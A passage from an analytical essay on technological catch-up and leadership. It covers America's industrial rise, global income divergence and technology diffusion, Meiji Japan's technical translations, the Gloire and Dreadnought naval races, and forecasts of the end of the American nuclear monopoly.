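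For the American case, Ding considers steel, chemicals, electrical equipment and cars as possible leading sectors. Most of them became important too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power installed in American factories in 1899 and 25% in 1909, and the whole country had only 8,000 cars in 1900. His table lists 29 major innovations in these sectors between 1850 and 1914, and American firms were first with only six. Britain had a practical steam turbine in 1884, but in 1912 the country generated only about a fifth as much electricity per head as the United States. American productivity growth was also spread across many industries, and those based on the period's great inventions, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, contributed only 29% of it between 1899 and 1909.

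Ding's own candidate is interchangeable manufacture, in which specialized machine tools made parts so uniform that workers could assemble them with little hand-fitting. The method spread from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. British machine tools were better, but British visitors in the 1850s noticed that Americans used machinery in almost every industry. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much mechanical power per hour worked as British or German industry.

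He attributes this to technical education. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded colleges that taught agriculture and the mechanical arts, and the number of engineering schools grew from six that year to 126 in 1917. By 1906 the United States had about ten times as many engineering students as Britain. Ding said in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) that Germany also trained many mechanical engineers, but that they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry. William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that American counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialized decades later, although engineers may also have moved to places with good prospects.

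This is good evidence against the leading-sector theory in the American case, but it does not fully explain the overtaking. American manufacturing productivity rose from 1.7 to 2.0 times Britain's level between 1880 and 1910, as Ding's theory would predict, but it had been 2.4 times Britain's level in 1840, before most of the engineering schools existed. Ding also acknowledges that machine-using industries were a minority of manufacturing, which produced less than a quarter of national income. His theory better explains how the United States kept a large productivity lead while doubling manufacturing's share of its workforce between 1849 and 1909.

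The history of the dye industry supports Ding's claim that the country that invents a technology need not end up leading the industry built on it. But Germany took the lead in dyes through highly trained scientists and company research, which Ding considers less important than a broad base of ordinary engineers.

### A large market and cheap resources

The historian John Habakkuk traced America's manufacturing lead to its land. Because Americans could make a living by farming, factory owners had to pay high wages and so had a reason to buy labour-saving machines. The machines used a lot of raw materials, but these were cheap in America. American customers also accepted more uniform goods, so factories could standardize production. British firms had plenty of skilled craftsmen and fewer natural resources, so it made sense to keep making customized goods. This is close to Allen's explanation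 of why the spinning jenny was profitable in England but not in France.

The American market was also growing fast. The United States had fewer people than the United Kingdom in 1850 but about twice as many by 1910. Tariffs reserved much of this market for American firms. In 1903, American tariffs on a sample of British exports averaged 73%, compared with 25% for German tariffs.

These advantages help explain why America's manufacturing lead appeared early and lasted, but they explain its timing less well. In 1840, American manufacturing workers already produced more than twice as much per person as their British counterparts, while American miners produced only 64% as much as British miners. That figure reached 161% by 1910, after vast iron ore deposits opened near Lake Superior. Irwin argues that this ore made American iron and steel cheap enough to help turn the country into a net exporter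 of manufactures. Minerals therefore strengthened an existing lead. Alexander Field also found that American manufacturing did not use more capital per worker than British manufacturing in the nineteenth century, which counts against Habakkuk's argument unless capital is limited to machines and excludes buildings.

A large market probably helped American railways and telegraphs, which could spread their costs over more traffic. It helped shops less, because American customers lived further apart.

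Market size and resources cannot explain Germany's lead over Britain in dyes. Britain had the coal tar and the largest textile industry, but its firms sold coal-tar chemicals to Germany, and its textile makers bought them back as dyes.

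## The rest of the world: faster arrival of technology, wider income gaps

The United States and Germany were successful followers, but most other countries fell further behind the leaders during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, even though new technologies took less and less time to reach them.

### Two centuries of divergence

In 1800 income per head was about five times as high in Britain as in what is now Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high, after adjusting for Mali's lower prices. The figure for 1800 is rough, because there are no direct estimates for Mali before 1950 and the comparison relies on West African figures. Anything between four and six is plausible. Income per head grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster in Britain, but over more than two centuries that was enough to produce this change.

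Few poor countries have income records from the nineteenth century. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) therefore estimates the lowest income a country could have had, which it puts at $250 per person per year (in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power). No country on record has stayed below that level for long. At $250, Pritchett's statistical model predicts that 765 of every 1,000 children would have died before the age of five, and a population cannot sustain itself if more than about 600 do.

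American income per head rose more than fourfold between 1870 and 1960. Any country that kept pace, even from the minimum plausible income of about $250, would therefore have had at least $1,000 by 1960. Of the 125 countries with data for that year, 42 had less, so the gap between their incomes and America's must have widened.

| | 1870 | 1960 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, income per head | $2,063 | $9,895 | $18,054 |
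| Poorest country, income per head | $250 (assumed) | $257 (Ethiopia) | $399 (Chad) |
| Ratio of richest to poorest, as Pritchett gives it | 8.7 | 38.5 | 45.2 |
| Absolute gap between the two | $1,813 | $9,638 | $17,655 |
| Average of 17 rich countries divided by average of all others | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The ratio of income per person in the richest country to that in the poorest rose about fivefold, and the absolute gap grew almost tenfold. Measuring the gap as a time lag is of little use here, because income per person in Chad in 1990 was less than a fifth of the American level in 1870.

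The income ratio between the richest and poorest countries clearly rose, but the fivefold figure is uncertain. Pritchett treats the United States as the richest country throughout, but the same paper puts Australia at $3,192 in 1870. With Australia as the leader, the ratio would have been about 13 in 1870 and would have grown about 3.5-fold by 1990. But if the poorest country had more than $250 in 1870, the ratio was lower then and has risen by more.

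The 17 rich countries converged among themselves over the same period, with the poorer ones generally growing faster. The economist Brad DeLong pointed out that this is almost true by definition, because a list of today's rich countries includes Japan, which started poor and caught up, and leaves out Argentina, which started fairly rich and fell behind.

### Separating arrival from use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested whether incomes diverged because new technology took too long to reach poor countries. They used data for 139 countries on 25 technologies, ranging from the mechanised spindles of 1779 to the internet.

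Their data record quantities, such as telephone lines, tons of steel or numbers of computers. When they plot the logarithm of such a quantity, relative to the size of the economy, against time, the curve has much the same shape in every country. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. A country that adopts late has its curve further to the right, and a country that uses the technology less has its curve lower down. In simplified form:

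log of use = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The term a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology, while b and c are the same for all countries. The full equation also adjusts for income and for the general productivity of each group of countries.

Comin and Mestieri can estimate the lag because the logarithm on the right rises by 0.41 between the second and third years after a technology arrives, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. A curve that is still bending sharply must therefore belong to a country that adopted recently, even if nobody recorded the first telephone. Once the curves straighten, the remaining difference in their heights measures intensity of use. The method fails where the data cover only the straight part, and Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their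 estimates as implausible or imprecise.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, in years | Intensity of use in the average country (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
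| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags fell everywhere, but faster in poor countries. According to Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach the rest. One invented in 1983 took about 11 years to reach Western countries and 14 to reach the rest. The extra wait outside the West shrank from 42 years to about three.

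The gap in intensity of use, however, widened. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries used an invention from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, and an invention from 1983 only about 24% as intensively. The second figure is probably too low, because the table shows wider gaps for telephones and cars than for computers. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline in relative intensity fits the data better than a single drop around 1860, but the steady decline explains only 11% of the variation.

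### Why incomes diverged while lags shrank

In Comin and Mestieri's model, when growth is steady, the ratio of Western to non-Western income is:

ratio = exp(gL) × exp(i/0.7)

The first factor is the basic relation between growth and lag, where g is the frontier's growth rate and L is the extra time that non-Western countries wait. In the second factor, i is the gap in intensity of use, measured in logarithms. Dividing by 0.7 accounts for the additional equipment and materials that an economy uses when its technology is more productive.

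Before the Industrial Revolution, the frontier grew by about 0.2% a year, so a 42-year wait put poor countries only slightly behind, and the first factor was only 1.09. At modern frontier growth of 2% a year, the same wait raises the factor to 2.3, but a three-year wait brings it back down to about 1.07. The extra wait shrank by roughly as much as growth rose, so in the long run the two changes together would have left the factor about where it started.

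The gap in intensity grew. On the fitted trends, it was a factor of about 2.4 for the technologies of 1820 and 7.5 for those of 1983. A country can therefore get every new machine within a few years of the leader and still fall far behind if most of its workers never use them.

Comin and Mestieri fed these trends into a simulation in which frontier growth jumps from 0.2% to 2% in 1765. Western growth picks up around 1830 and growth elsewhere around 1870. By 2000 the ratio of Western to non-Western income is 2.95 times its 1820 level. In the historical data the ratio rose by a factor of 3.9, from 1.9 to 7.2, so they conclude that the spread of technology accounts for 75% of the divergence. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from their 2013 draft. Both percentages are calculated by dividing the simulated multiple by the historical one. Dividing the percentage increases instead, 195% in the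 simulation by about 290% in the data, gives two-thirds, which would be an equally fair summary.

Lags in adopting technology and the intensity of its use mattered at different times. In the simulation, lags account for half of the income divergence during the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, they pushed incomes toward convergence. If the gap in intensity had stayed at its original size, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

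The simulation has some weaknesses. It makes Western incomes grow by 0.8% a year between 1820 and 1913, below the historical 1.2%. The Western group also includes Japan, so the study groups countries partly by how they turned out, as Pritchett's list does. And poor countries may use few cars simply because their people are poor. Comin and Mestieri's main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When they let it rise faster than income, the share of the divergence they could account for fell from 75% to 67%, which weakens the result but does not overturn it.

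They do not claim to know why the gap in intensity grew. Recent technologies do not consistently need more capital than older ones, geography has not changed, and the quality of institutions has converged, so none of these easily explains it. One possible reason is the one Allen gave for the spinning jenny's failure in France, where labour was too cheap for the machine to be profitable. If that holds more generally, divergence reinforces itself, because a country whose wages fall further behind has less reason to buy labour-saving machines.

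Instability may also help explain the wider income gaps. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, compared 141 countries between 1950 and 2011. Poor countries grew at least as fast as rich ones in the years when their economies grew, but the poorest grew in only 62% of years, compared with 84% for the richest. Poor countries also shrank faster in bad years. If every economy gained 4% in a good year and lost 4% in a bad one, the richest countries would average 2.7% growth a year and the poorest about 1%. This explanation may overlap with low intensity of use, because a factory that wars or financial crises keep closing would also show up as low intensity of use.

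### Late starters that caught up

Countries that did catch up generally grew much faster than the early leaders had at the same level of income. By Pritchett's figures, Britain's income per head was $2,740 in 1870. At its average growth rate over the next 90 years, it took about 65 years to double. The United States, starting from $2,063, took about 41 years. Japan reached roughly $3,300 in 1960, slightly above Britain's 1870 level. At its growth rate over the next two decades, its income doubled in a little over 11 years.

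Japan could grow this fast because other countries had already invented most of what it needed. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, a follower grows faster the further behind it is, so later starters should have shorter doubling times. But Chad was much further behind than Japan and hardly grew at all. The model describes countries that are copying and takes the rate of copying as given.

In Parente and Prescott's (2003) theory, a country's living standards begin to rise steadily when its production reaches a critical level of efficiency. They argue that countries reach that level at different times because some societies restrict their citizens' choice of technology more than others do, not because the stock of available knowledge differs. A guild blocking a new machine would be one such restriction.

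Countries that began to catch up did not always succeed. Dowrick and DeLong note that between the two world wars, the Soviet Union, colonial Ghana and Argentina all seemed to be closing the gap. They regard successful convergence as the exception, limited to certain regions and periods.

### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan's early industrialization is a difficult case for Parente and Prescott, because Japan removed many restrictions well before its industry grew quickly. It moved to free trade in 1858, and after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 a new government carried out sweeping reforms. Yet in 1883 about 80% of Japan's exports were still primary products, and income per head had grown by only 0.6% a year since 1870. Between 1883 and 1896, the share of manufactures in exports tripled, and it stayed at around 60% until the Second World War.

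Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that the change was in the supply of technical books in Japanese. They searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84% of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. The numbers for Chinese, Hindi and Turkish were similarly small, although libraries held many other books in those languages. If this is right, countries did not all have access to the same knowledge, whatever their laws allowed.

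Japan also started with few technical books. Hiring translators was not enough to change this, because Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery. A publisher who coined the vocabulary would have borne the whole cost, while every rival used the words for free. The government solved the problem by producing a large technical dictionary and paying for translations. About 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

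The timing fits, but the 1880s brought other changes to Japan, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. For each industry, they measured how closely the wording of English technical manuals matched summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals share far more vocabulary with the patents than charcoal manuals do, so textile makers had more to gain from reading about British technology. This measure does not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate.

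Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year higher and productivity growth 1.2 points higher. The relationship appeared only after the books were available, and until 1890 Japan's exports, like those of the rest of Asia, were shifting away from the industries that relied most on British technology. The relationship was similar but weaker in regions where people spoke one of the four main technical languages, and other regions on average had none.

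This is strong evidence that written knowledge mattered. A change that helped all Japanese exporters equally, such as a cheaper currency, could not have produced the pattern, though the study cannot fully rule out some other change that began to favour machine-using industries around 1890. Juhász and colleagues describe access to technical knowledge as probably necessary for industrialization but not sufficient. They also note that many poor regions built railways and banks in this period without industrializing as Japan did, which makes those reforms a weak explanation for Japan's success.

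Japan also learned to use the machines well. It had no modern cotton mills in 1870, but by 1910 its mills produced 96% to 98% as much per unit of capital as British ones, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark. Chinese mills produced 66% to 79% as much.

Even so, the Meiji reforms did not make Japan rich quickly. On Pritchett's figures, British income per head was 4.4 times Japan's in 1870 and about 2.2 times in 1960, but Britain was growing slowly. American income per head was 3.3 times Japan's in 1870 and still about three times in 1960, after a world war that Japan lost. Industrialization had allowed Japan to keep pace with the frontier while most countries fell behind. Japan did most of its catching up with the United States between 1960 and 1980, when the income ratio fell to about 1.4 and Japan's lag shrank from about 60 years to about 15.

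South Korean and Chinese officials who had studied in Japan adopted similar policies on technical knowledge after the Second World War.

### Catching up since the 1990s

For most of the twentieth century, poor countries did not catch up with rich ones on average. Broadberry and Wallis found no systematic catching up over the whole period from 1950 to 2011. But two separate studies, one by Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You and the other by Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian, found that poor countries on average began to grow faster than rich ones at some point between about 1990 and 2000. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian called this a new era of unconditional convergence, meaning that poor countries were catching up even without adjusting for differences such as schooling and institutions. They attributed it to faster growth in poor countries and not only to slower growth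 in rich ones.

The use of technology may have changed in the same direction. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended Comin and Mestieri's work to 31 technologies. Among those invented before 1990, the gap in intensity of use was again wider for more recent inventions. It narrowed for the three invented later, all of them generations of mobile network. By the study's estimates, developing countries used 2G networks 110% as intensively as advanced economies, 3G 98% and 4G 135%. Many of these countries had leapfrogged the leaders by skipping landlines.

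The mobile figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The method also adjusts for income, so full coverage gives a poor country a higher score than a rich one. For mobile phones themselves, which the study dates to 1973, intensity in developing countries was only about 43% of the level in advanced countries, and for the internet it was about 44%. Fink and colleagues do not claim that digital technology caused incomes to converge, and three closely related technologies are too few to establish a new trend.

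The figures for renewable energy are perhaps more encouraging. Developing countries in the sample used wind power about as intensively as advanced economies, and solar power about 80% as intensively. But the estimates cover only 32 countries for wind and 35 for solar, and the poorest countries may be missing.

The income figures are also open to doubt, because an average across countries gives Chad the same weight as China and so does not describe a typical person's experience. Weighting countries by population makes the recent picture look better, if anything. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Uneven development on a global scale* reports that rapid growth in poorer countries has reduced inequality among the world's citizens.

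The convergence is also slow, and the income ratio starts to fall long before the absolute gap does. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's income and grows at 4% a year while the leader grows at 2%. After 25 years, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's has fallen from 10 to about 6. The absolute gap keeps growing for about 83 years, and the follower needs almost 120 years to draw level. The actual catch-up has lasted two or three decades at most, and some evidence suggests that poor and rich countries have already begun to diverge again.

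## Battleships: new designs that made the leading navy's fleet obsolete

Britain lost its industrial lead over several decades but risked losing its naval lead within a few years. From 1817 to 1904 British governments aimed for a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined, a rule known as the two-power standard. France built the armoured Gloire in 1859 and Britain built HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and each new kind of battleship made most of Britain's existing fleet obsolete.

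### Why a new design costs the leader most

Obsolescence hurts the leader most because the leader owns the most equipment. Suppose the leader has 40 old battleships and the follower has 20. The table shows how many new ships the follower would need to match the leader if the leader had not yet built any.

| Value of an old ship (new ship = 1) | Leader's old fleet, in new ships | Follower's old fleet, in new ships | New ships the follower needs |
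|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 1/10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The leading navy's old fleet is always twice the size of its rival's, but the absolute gap between them shrinks when measured in new ships. Once both sides have replaced their old ships, the ratio between their fleets depends only on how fast each builds.

How much value the old ships lose is therefore crucial. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, has claimed that one new ship could defeat a whole older fleet, which would make old ships almost worthless. The naval annual Jane's Fighting Ships rated Dreadnought as equal to only two or three ordinary battleships.

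The leader therefore has a reason not to innovate. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) recounts that Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design when France began building *Gloire*, argued that a country with so large a navy should not introduce costly new types of ship until a foreign power forced it to. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) explains why Britain could wait. By the late nineteenth century, British-built or British-owned ships carried 80 to 90% of ocean trade, and British yards could build complex warships faster and more cheaply than anyone else, so the navy could let rivals experiment and then outbuild them in whatever worked.

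In the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, the leader keeps using the old technique after the follower switches to a new one. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, also preferred not to be the first to adopt a new design, but it intended to adopt one as soon as a rival did.

### Gloire and Warrior

Steam power had already reduced Britain's lead before anyone put armour on a seagoing battleship. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* lists about 70 wooden sailing battleships for Britain and about 35 for France. In steam-powered wooden battleships, Britain led by only 16 to 13 in 1855 and 58 to 49 in 1860.

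Explosive shells made all these wooden ships vulnerable. During the Crimean War, France and Britain built floating gun batteries covered in iron, and in 1855 three French ones withstood many hits while bombarding a Russian fort. The French designer Dupuy de Lôme then combined armour, steam and shell-firing guns in a large seagoing ship. He promised that one such ship among wooden ones would be like a lion in a flock of sheep. His ship, Gloire, had about four and a half inches of iron over a wooden hull and entered service in August 1860.

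Britain ordered its reply, HMS Warrior, in May 1859, and the ship entered service in August 1861, a year after Gloire. Warrior was nearly twice as large and had an iron hull, but armour covered only 56% of it. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called the ship "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". Fuller's *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* shares some of these doubts, because Britain wanted ships that could sail anywhere in the world when the immediate danger was in the Channel. The cost of Warrior rose from an estimated £31.50 a ton to about £42.

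Alarm peaked in February 1861, when the Admiralty learned that France had ordered ten more ironclads. The Admiralty's naval members warned that the French might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. StrategyPage's counts of ironclads in service show how the race turned out.

| | 1861 | 1862 | 1863 | 1864 | 1866 | 1868 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
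| Britain | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 27 | 34 |

StrategyPage is a popular site and gives no sources, but its figures fit the naval historian Andrew Lambert's account in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*. Lambert also dates Britain's recovery of undisputed superiority to 1864. France had a narrow lead in 1862 and did not finish the ten new ships until 1865 to 1867.

Britain caught up partly by using materials meant for the old kind of ship. In 1861 it had nine wooden battleships under construction, with seasoned timber for them all and engines for most. The Admiralty ordered five of them converted to ironclads that year. The first, Royal Oak, was ready in 1863, two years before any of the French ships it was meant to match. Private shipyards could also build iron hulls in large numbers because they already built iron merchant ships. The Admiralty ordered four huge iron frigates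 in 1861.

France could not match Britain's ironclad building. Breemer notes that Britain made more than four times as much pig iron as France, but he doubts that a shortage of iron forced France to use wooden hulls, since one ship needed only about 2,000 tons. Money probably limited France more than iron did. Britain spent about £1 million a year on ironclads, but the wooden ships they replaced would have cost at least £600,000, so the extra expense was small for a government that could raise income tax. In December 1861 Napoleon III gave up the power to raise extra funds without consulting the French legislature, which Lambert regards as effectively ending the race.

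Lambert also argues that Napoleon III wanted a cheap fleet to put diplomatic pressure on Britain and lost interest when this failed. The race therefore does not show what would have happened against a more determined rival. But the pressure failed in large part because France faced the prospect of being outbuilt, so Britain's shipbuilding capacity helped it resist the pressure even before the ships were finished.

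Gloire's advantage was brief. In late 1862 a new British gun fired a shot through a copy of Warrior's armour, and by 1865 ironclads needed six or seven inches of iron. But France continued to lead in design for decades. By Breemer's account, Britain launched its first battleship with breech-loading guns on open, armoured mountings ten years after France, and began using steel extensively in armoured ships about seven years after. Britain still kept its lead in ships and remained the leading naval power, partly because France's defeat by Prussia in 1870 removed the French threat.

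### HMS Dreadnought

By 1900 a typical battleship had four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones. Its piston engines drove it at 15 to 18 knots, but could not run at full speed for long without risking a breakdown. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and no medium-sized guns. Its main guns were all the same size, which made their fire easier to direct. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which let it sustain almost 21 knots. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), this combination let it outfight any other battleship afloat.

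Britain also built Dreadnought unusually quickly. Workers at Portsmouth laid the keel in October 1905, and the ship entered service 14 months later, in December 1906. They saved time by using guns and turrets made for other ships. The first comparable American ships, begun in December 1906, took over three years. Germany's first, Nassau, did not enter service until October 1909.

Britain had more battleships at risk of becoming obsolete, having completed about 40 of the older kind between 1895 and 1908, compared with Germany's 20. The next table includes battlecruisers in its count of new battleships. Battlecruisers had similar guns but less armour and more speed.

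| End of year | Britain | Germany | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 1908 | 3 | 0 | – | 3 |
| 1909 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 9 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 1912 | 22 | 13 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 1913 | 27 | 17 | 1.6 | 10 |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 | 12 |

Britain was never behind, but its head start shrank. Germany's first dreadnought entered service almost three years after HMS Dreadnought, but its seventeenth came little more than a year after Britain's seventeenth. The ratio of British to German dreadnoughts fell until 1911 and then hardly changed, while the difference in numbers more than doubled.

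The British total jumped in 1912, when six of the eight ships ordered in 1909 entered service. In 1908 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval expansion, had persuaded the German parliament to fund four large ships a year instead of three. The British government had been planning to slow its own shipbuilding, but after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", it ordered the eight ships.

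These ships cost between £2 million and £3 million each. Britain's yearly naval spending rose from about £33 million in 1905 to £49 million in 1913, and Germany's rose from about £11 million to £23 million. Britain went from spending about three times as much as Germany to about twice as much, but the gap grew from about £22 million to £26 million.

Germany could not easily have spent more on its navy, although its economy was by then larger than Britain's. It was paying for the largest army in Europe, its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and its parliament resisted new taxes. From 1912 Germany gave priority to the army. Britain had only a small army to maintain, and after a constitutional struggle it paid for the extra ships with higher taxes. Germany's general industrial growth since 1870 mattered less here than shipyards and the money to keep them busy.

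Diplomacy also helped Britain. By 1905 France was moving towards an alignment with it, and Russia had lost most of its fleet in a war with Japan, so Britain could concentrate on outbuilding one rival instead of two.

### Did Dreadnought throw away an advantage?

Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that the Admiralty had in effect scrapped the whole British fleet at the height of its strength. Some historians later made the same criticism. The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete* claims that a British lead of 25 first-class battleships became a lead of one. The second figure includes only the new ships, as if the old ones had no value. If an old battleship was worth a third of a new one, as the higher of the two ratings in Jane's implies, Britain's older ships still gave it a lead over Germany equivalent to about seven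 Dreadnoughts.

Dreadnought's defenders reply that another navy was about to build such a ship. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea in 1903, and British naval leaders knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies had similar plans. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* notes that Japan began building Satsuma in 1905, designed to carry twelve 12-inch guns, but was so short of gun barrels that it fitted only four, plus twelve smaller guns. Although Satsuma wasn't completed as designed, it suggests that Britain could have delayed the new type by a few years at most.

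The case is less clear for Germany, Britain's most important rival. Tirpitz decided in 1905 to build such ships after his attaché in London reported the British plans, so Dreadnought probably led Germany to build them sooner. But Germany was already catching up in older battleships, completing eight from 1905 to 1908 while Britain completed ten. Britain had a larger proportional lead in the new type. The new ships also forced Germany to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its Baltic and North Sea bases, and it did not finish the work until the summer of 1914.

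Historians also disagree about what Sir John Fisher, the admiral behind Dreadnought, was trying to do. In Arthur Marder's account, published from 1961, Fisher was preparing for war with Germany and knew that British yards could build the new type more quickly and cheaply than anyone else. Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that Fisher's main problem was money, because Britain could no longer afford modern ships of every kind. Nicholas Lambert added in 1999 that Fisher wanted submarines to guard the British coast and fast battlecruisers to protect the empire. On this view, Dreadnought was a step towards replacing the traditional battle fleet, so Fisher would have minded less that it made older battleships obsolete. Navy General Board reports that in January 1907 Fisher described cost-effectiveness as the ship's main advantage.

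Ross thinks a leading navy can gain by speeding up technological change, because it can choose changes that suit it better than its rivals. He criticizes Britain for building Dreadnought instead of only battlecruisers, which Germany would have struggled to use far from home because it had few overseas bases. His argument is speculative, since battlecruisers depended on accurate long-range gunnery that the British navy had not yet achieved.

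The construction dates support Fisher's decision to move first. Britain had successfully let France move first with ironclads, but waiting left Britain with fewer of them than France in 1862, and it caught up quickly only because French yards were slow. Germany completed 17 ships in the four years after its first dreadnought entered service, so a similar delay in 1906 would have been more dangerous.

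Fisher was also right to worry about submarines. The two battle fleets met in force only once during the First World War, at Jutland in 1916, when Britain had 37 ships of the new type and Germany had 21. German submarines attacking merchant ships were a much greater threat to Britain, and more battleships could do little to stop them. Dreadnought was being refitted during Jutland, but it had rammed and sunk a German submarine in 1915.

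## The American nuclear monopoly and its aftermath, 1945 to 1972

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly therefore lasted 49 months, compared with the head start of almost three years that HMS Dreadnought gave Britain over Germany. The monopoly gave American governments little control over the Soviet Union, and the American lead in numbers of weapons kept growing for 16 years after it ended.

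An atomic, or fission, bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country must make it from uranium in a nuclear reactor and extract it chemically. Either route takes a lot of uranium and a new industry to process it.

### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

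Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that American guesses about how long the monopoly would last ranged from two years to 20 years to forever.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Chicago scientists under James Franck | 1948 or 1949 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | about 1951 |
| November 1945 | Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | 1960 to 1965 |
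| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | about 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 |
| October 1946 | American intelligence | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | British intelligence | by January 1951 |
| July 1948 and August 1949 | CIA | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Five days before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA issued its last estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the agency's forecasts had become more precise but less accurate since 1946. President Truman was convinced that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, according to Houghton (2013) in *The Principal Uncertainty*.

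Gordin points out that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest forecasts. Groves knew better than anyone how much industry the bomb had required, and he thought a country devastated by war could not repeat the effort. American industrialists agreed. DuPont had built the plutonium works at Hanford in 27 months with help from at least 10,000 other companies, and its president expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build such a plant even if it had the basic plans. But the Soviet Union started its first production reactor about 26 months after deciding to build the complex that housed it, although the chemical works took longer.

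Groves also believed that he had a monopoly on uranium. An Anglo-American trust under his direction controlled 97% of the world's known supply. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war because it had few uses, and the Soviet Union could also use much poorer ore than the Americans did. Houghton argues that Groves did not understand this. Ore containing only 1% or 2% uranium is common and usable, though it takes longer to refine.

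CIA analysts shared his assumption and held to it despite contrary evidence. By January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was reporting shipments to the Soviet Union of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that this would supply two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the reactors could not be running properly because pre-war geological surveys showed too little ore. They did not believe their own worst-case date for a Soviet bomb, January 1950, which was only about four months late.

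Forecasters also rarely said which milestone they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so they appeared to agree more than they did. Gordin found that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

Fay (2014), in *The only completely safe course*, defends the official estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. He argues that a range of 1950 to 1953 was close enough to plan on, but that policymakers kept a strategy suited to a monopoly because it was cheap. This defence is reasonable for the 1946 estimate, but the later estimates encouraged people to plan for the late end of the range, which was the wrong one.

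### What set the Soviet pace

Soviet physicists had worked out much of the theory of a nuclear chain reaction by 1941, when the German invasion stopped their work. Stalin authorized a small research project in 1942. In May 1945, its leaders were still asking for only about 400 more people for their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), says more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

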